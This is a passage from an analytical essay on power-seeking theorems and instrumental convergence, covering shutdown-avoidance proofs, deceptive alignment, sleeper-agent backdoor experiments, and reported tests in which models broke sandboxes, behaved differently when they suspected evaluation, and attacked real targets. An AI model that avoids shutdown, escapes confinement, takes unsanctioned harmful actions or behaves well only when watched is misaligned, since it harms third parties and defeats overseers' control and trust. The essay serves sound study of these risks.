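### What the objection undercuts

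Gallow proves what follows *if* desires meet his conditions. Facts about how companies train AI have no bearing on those proofs, so the objection that training selects goals gives no reason to think his theorems are false.

The critic might instead mean that the theorems do not apply to trained systems. This is largely right about the probability results, because training violates at least two of their conditions and even a slight influence on an AI's goals can change the probabilities a great deal. But the objection weakens Gallow's case against Bostrom less, since anyone who predicts an AI's behaviour from ignorance of its goals has the same problem.

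A commenter on Gallow's draft raised the objection mainly against Gallow's opponents. The commenter was inclined to agree with Gallow's conclusion, but thought he should have attacked the whole idea of what "most goals" would lead an agent to do. The commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is by how often our actual training procedures produce them, and that it is "far from obvious" that those procedures favour dangerous ones. The commenter compared arguments for AI doom to a misuse of the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem states that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. Some people misuse it to conclude that AI can't progress, overlooking that the problems we actually face have structure that a good method can exploit.

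This comment partly meets Gallow's request, elsewhere in the discussion, for a better distribution than his own. It identifies the source of the right distribution but doesn't describe the distribution itself. Training procedures also differ between companies and change over time, so there may be no single distribution to describe. The proposed distribution fits real systems, unlike Gallow's, but we mostly don't know what it is, so we can't calculate with it as we can with his. Gallow could readily accept this, since he ends his paper by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

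Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised a similar challenge to Turner and colleagues, under the name "designer neutrality". They assume almost nothing about the people who design AI agents, and prove that any desirable reward function has many undesirable permutations. Thorstad answers that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and that a theorem ignoring those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement. He allows that choosing the right rewards may turn out to be hard, but says "this must be argued for, not assumed". Anyone who expects designers to succeed should also have to argue for it.

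Thorstad then supports the challenge with Gallow's results, which suggest that if we assume little about designers, we can expect agents to pursue only a few of the supposedly convergent means, such as keeping their options open. He concludes that neutrality about designers is a poor starting point for showing that AI would seek power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity. His argument requires only that his opponents have assumed no more than Gallow does, not that real AI systems have random desires, which makes it a good model of how to use Gallow's paper. In the 2026 paper, he no longer lists designer neutrality as a separate challenge, but he makes the related point that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with most permutations of them is little evidence of what it will do.

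Tarsney's theorems are friendlier to Bostrom, but he is just as careful about their scope. He notes that he has not argued that real AI systems will have random goals, or even nearly random ones. His results are compatible with such systems reliably having little interest in power. He also explains why results about random goals could still matter. If agents with most possible goals would pursue power, then developers have a default tendency to train out, and they may struggle to be very confident before release that they have succeeded. This is a sensible use of the results, but it relies on a further claim about how difficult alignment is, which Tarsney does not defend. Gallow's results also matter to this argument, because the weaker the default tendency, the less developers have to train out.

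The objection doesn't restore the instrumental convergence thesis, because training can push an agent away from resources as well as toward them. Defenders of the thesis need further assumptions, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, propose some about the environment. They accept that, as Gallow contends, some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we are totally ignorant of AI systems' goals. But people might constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In such hostile conditions, a desire for survival or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

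Assumptions about the environment are not enough by themselves, however. By Proposition 3, a resolute Sia with random desires is as likely to prefer a given plan in which she lets people replace her as a given plan in which she resists, however hostile her surroundings. Bad treatment gives her a reason to resist only if it prevents something she wants. Cappelen and colleagues therefore also need an assumption about goals, though perhaps only the modest one that AI systems will usually want to get something done. Defenders of convergence need an argument about training to show that it makes such goals likely and that these goals favour power once the system is in use. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár try to provide one.

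## Whether trained agents would still seek power

Krakovna and Kramár argue that training determines what an agent wants in the situations it trains on but leaves much undetermined about what it wants elsewhere. Their proof builds on an earlier theorem about how often an agent's choice changes when we shuffle its goals.

### Shuffling an agent's goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision procedure *retargetable* if permuting its goal parameters can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0, in one of the six possible orders.

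| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man does best by dying in two of the orders and by surviving in the other four. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's or the apple's turns either order that favours dying into one that favours survival, and the four results are all different. The theorem generalises this. Suppose $n$ different swaps each turn any goal that favours option A into one that favours option B, and the results are all different. Then among the shuffled versions of any goal, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least $n$ to one. For Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. Gallow's bias toward keeping more choices works in much the same way.

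A procedure can be retargetable without maximising anything. One that reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only on a 1 is retargetable, but one that always sends him to the ghost is not. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores better, could probably learn to fetch whichever items the designers reward, including those in other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

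That is a count of what designers could ask for, so it faces Thorstad's challenge about designer neutrality. It also depends on whether we shuffle first moves or final outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. A procedure retargetable over first moves will usually choose one of the other four moves and die, while one retargetable over final outcomes will usually climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind more useful and more worrying, which is reasonable because developers want systems they can direct at outcomes. But the two counts lead to opposite predictions about the same move, so we need a reason to prefer one before we predict what a trained agent will do.

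### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, keep the designers' reward function fixed and count the goals an agent might learn from it. A goal here assigns a number to each state of the environment, and these numbers can differ from the designers' rewards. The *training-compatible goals* are those for which the agent's behaviour on its training data would be optimal.

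In their example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end would behave identically in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the proof, the agent arrives in a new state that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, which leads for certain to a final state that it visits only once. The other actions keep it running among states that are also new to it. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can keep coming back to them. No state has a negative reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The total weight of the agent's visits to a recurrent state is therefore

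$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at each step the agent spends in that state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can enter the state immediately and stay there, $V = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

If the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for the shutdown state must be at least $V$ times the reward for the recurrent state. When $V$ is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards reverses the agent's choice, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on. For example, suppose $V$ is 10 and the rewards are 8 for shutdown and 0.5 for the recurrent state. Staying on is worth 5, so the agent accepts shutdown. After the swap, shutdown is worth 0.5 and staying on is worth 80, so the agent avoids shutdown. Neither state appeared in training, so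 Krakovna and Kramár count the new goal as training-compatible too.

If $V$ is greater than 1 for $n$ recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown can be paired with $n$ different goals that favour avoiding it. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that are not indifferent between the two therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 percent when $n$ is nine. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $V$ grows without limit, so $n$ eventually counts every recurrent state the agent can reach.

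### Ignorance about new situations

Krakovna and Kramár get from "most goals" to "probably" by assuming that training picks the agent's goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely. The swapping argument needs only the slightly weaker assumption that exchanging the rewards of two unseen states leaves a goal's probability unchanged. Tarsney makes the same assumption about agents whose goals we know nothing about. Krakovna and Kramár account for training in the states the agent has already visited and apply the assumption only to unseen states, but the unseen states are the ones that matter for whether the agent will accept shutdown.

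CoinRun is evidence against that assumption. If the agent's goal had been drawn uniformly at random, its rewards in the new levels would have been unrelated to its rewards in the old ones, and we would not expect it to run so reliably to the end. It had apparently learned to favour a feature that the old and new levels shared. The researchers may not have known in advance which feature it would be, but what the agent favoured in the new levels was clearly related to its training.

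If training taught an agent to value following its operators' instructions, it might also favour the shutdown state over every recurrent state, however many there were. If training taught it to value a rising score, it would probably want to stay on. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it learned to follow instructions and will accept shutdown, and that otherwise its goal is drawn uniformly at random. With nine recurrent states, the guaranteed chance that it avoids shutdown falls from 90 percent to 18 percent. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and the theorem can't be used to estimate the real one.

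Krakovna and Kramár also assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training. A deployed assistant usually can, since it can go on answering questions and writing code as before. Dropping this assumption needn't weaken their conclusion, because an agent that had learned to value its familiar work would have an extra reason to avoid shutdown. But that reason would come from what the agent learned in training, not from counting how many possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

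The discount factor matters because a short-sighted agent gains little by staying on. For recurrent states in which the agent can remain, $V$ is greater than 1 up to 22 steps away when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only one step away when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

The ban on negative rewards matters too, because it ensures that staying on never gives the agent a negative total reward. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1, and the only alternative is a state with a reward of −0.5 per visit and a $V$ of 10. The agent prefers −1 to −5 and accepts shutdown. If we swap the two rewards, it prefers −0.5 to −10 and still accepts. If the two rewards are independent and each is as likely to be negative as positive, the agent accepts shutdown half the time, as we would expect from Gallow's Proposition 3. When the agent can choose among many recurrent states, the bias toward staying on reappears, because at least one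 of them will probably have a positive reward.

### When every goal earns a high score

The proof has a further gap, because a swap keeps a goal training-compatible only if the agent couldn't have reached the new states from its training states. Otherwise, a large reward in a new state might have given it a reason to act differently in training. A capable agent might well think its behaviour in training can bring about its release, and some people think this would stop training from selecting final goals at all.

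Suppose a system knows that it is in training and wants there to be as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it scores badly, training will change it, and it will make fewer paperclips, so it tries to score well. A system that wanted to count grains of sand would do the same. If all such systems score equally well, reward selects for capability and does not favor any of their final goals over the others. Proponents of this argument conclude that those goals will be effectively random.

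*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls this behaviour "deceptive alignment". Training corrects a short-sighted system because it acts on its unwanted goal immediately, while a far-sighted one does what its trainers reward until training is over. The paper cites an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues taught language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, using the date to distinguish the two. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. This shows that training can fail to remove a hidden tendency, but the researchers had put the tendency there on purpose, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary training would produce one.

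Some goals could still be more likely than others even if reward puts no pressure on final goals. The system may keep goals it got from another source, such as the human text it learned from or an earlier stage of training when it was too weak to pretend. Proponents answer that further training would replace the early system with a more capable one whose goals are stored elsewhere. They point to small networks that first memorise answers and later switch to a general solution. But the more capable system might reuse the old goals, and any new goals could still be biased in some direction.

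Proponents accept that training may favour goals with short descriptions. "More paperclips" and "fewer paperclips" are about equally short, so a goal and its mirror image might be equally likely, in which case Proposition 3 would still hold. But independence would fail, because a short description usually picks out a feature that many worlds share, like the lake's level in the example where Sia always takes the large pump. So even if this argument for random goals succeeds, it gives Gallow's sceptical conclusion little support.

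The argument also applies to good goals. A system that wants what its trainers want will score at least as well as one that pretends to, and it doesn't have to work out when to pretend.

### Training that reinforces power-seeking

Training might also make agents want power for its own sake, as Ngo predicted in 2021. Ngo and colleagues develop the idea with the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, training is more likely to instil a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training on these tasks could repeatedly reinforce a desire to acquire resources. In the earlier example with shifted means, this would raise the mean for gathering resources.

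They describe a small experiment in which something similar happened. Researchers rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. When the researchers tested them with more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

The agents could acquire this habit because collecting surplus keys never lowered their scores in training. If the tasks had included a deadline and plenty of keys, agents that stopped collecting in time would have scored better. Whether training reinforces a general desire for resources therefore depends on how often hoarding lowers an agent's score. Developers can also penalise power-seeking directly, but Ngo and his co-authors warn that this may teach systems to seek power where nobody is watching closely. They accept that systems might learn good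 goals alongside bad ones, and that the good goals might prevent serious harm. But they worry that a system that wants both honesty and money will find schemes that are honest by its own standards but not by ours.

They also cite two comparisons of differently trained language models. In text-based games, Alexander Pan and colleagues found that models trained to maximise the game's score took the most power-seeking actions. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models, and those trained more on human feedback, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. The first result concerns behaviour in fictional settings, and the second concerns stated desires. Both suggest that training can push models toward seeking power, although the models tested are several generations old.

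### What tests of current models show

More recent tests suggest that training can also reduce power-seeking. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

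Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the lower rate, since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable agents will take extra resources however developers train them. But we can't tell from it which change in training lowered the rate, and differences in the models' other abilities may have contributed.

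Another possibility is that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic examined the models' internal states to try to measure how often they acted on such thoughts. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a writer called cheema, discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

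Suppose that awareness always stopped the model from reaching outside the sandbox. If awareness affected 43 percent of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be about 5 percent, still far below Mythos 5's. If it affected 96 percent, the rate in the rest would be about 78 percent. The percentages come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

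Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied simulated versions of the evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

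XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour can also increase while others decrease. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints.

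We can't infer what a model ultimately wants from any of these rates. A model that cares only about finishing its task might take outside resources because they help, and so might one with a hidden long-term goal. Anthropic favoured the first explanation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company was "fairly confident" that the model's concerning behaviour was an unwanted way of doing what users had asked. This would be a modest case of instrumental convergence, arising from a goal that training had made likely, and would fall far short of the power-seeking that Thorstad thinks an argument for catastrophe requires.

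Low rates are equally ambiguous, because a model might avoid outside resources out of respect for its limits or because it expects someone to be watching. Each test rules out some goals, but many others still fit everything the model has done. Researchers can also look for clues in the reasoning that models write down, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The sandbox tests also measured a different behaviour from the one in Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, which is about avoiding shutdown rather than using files from outside a sandbox.
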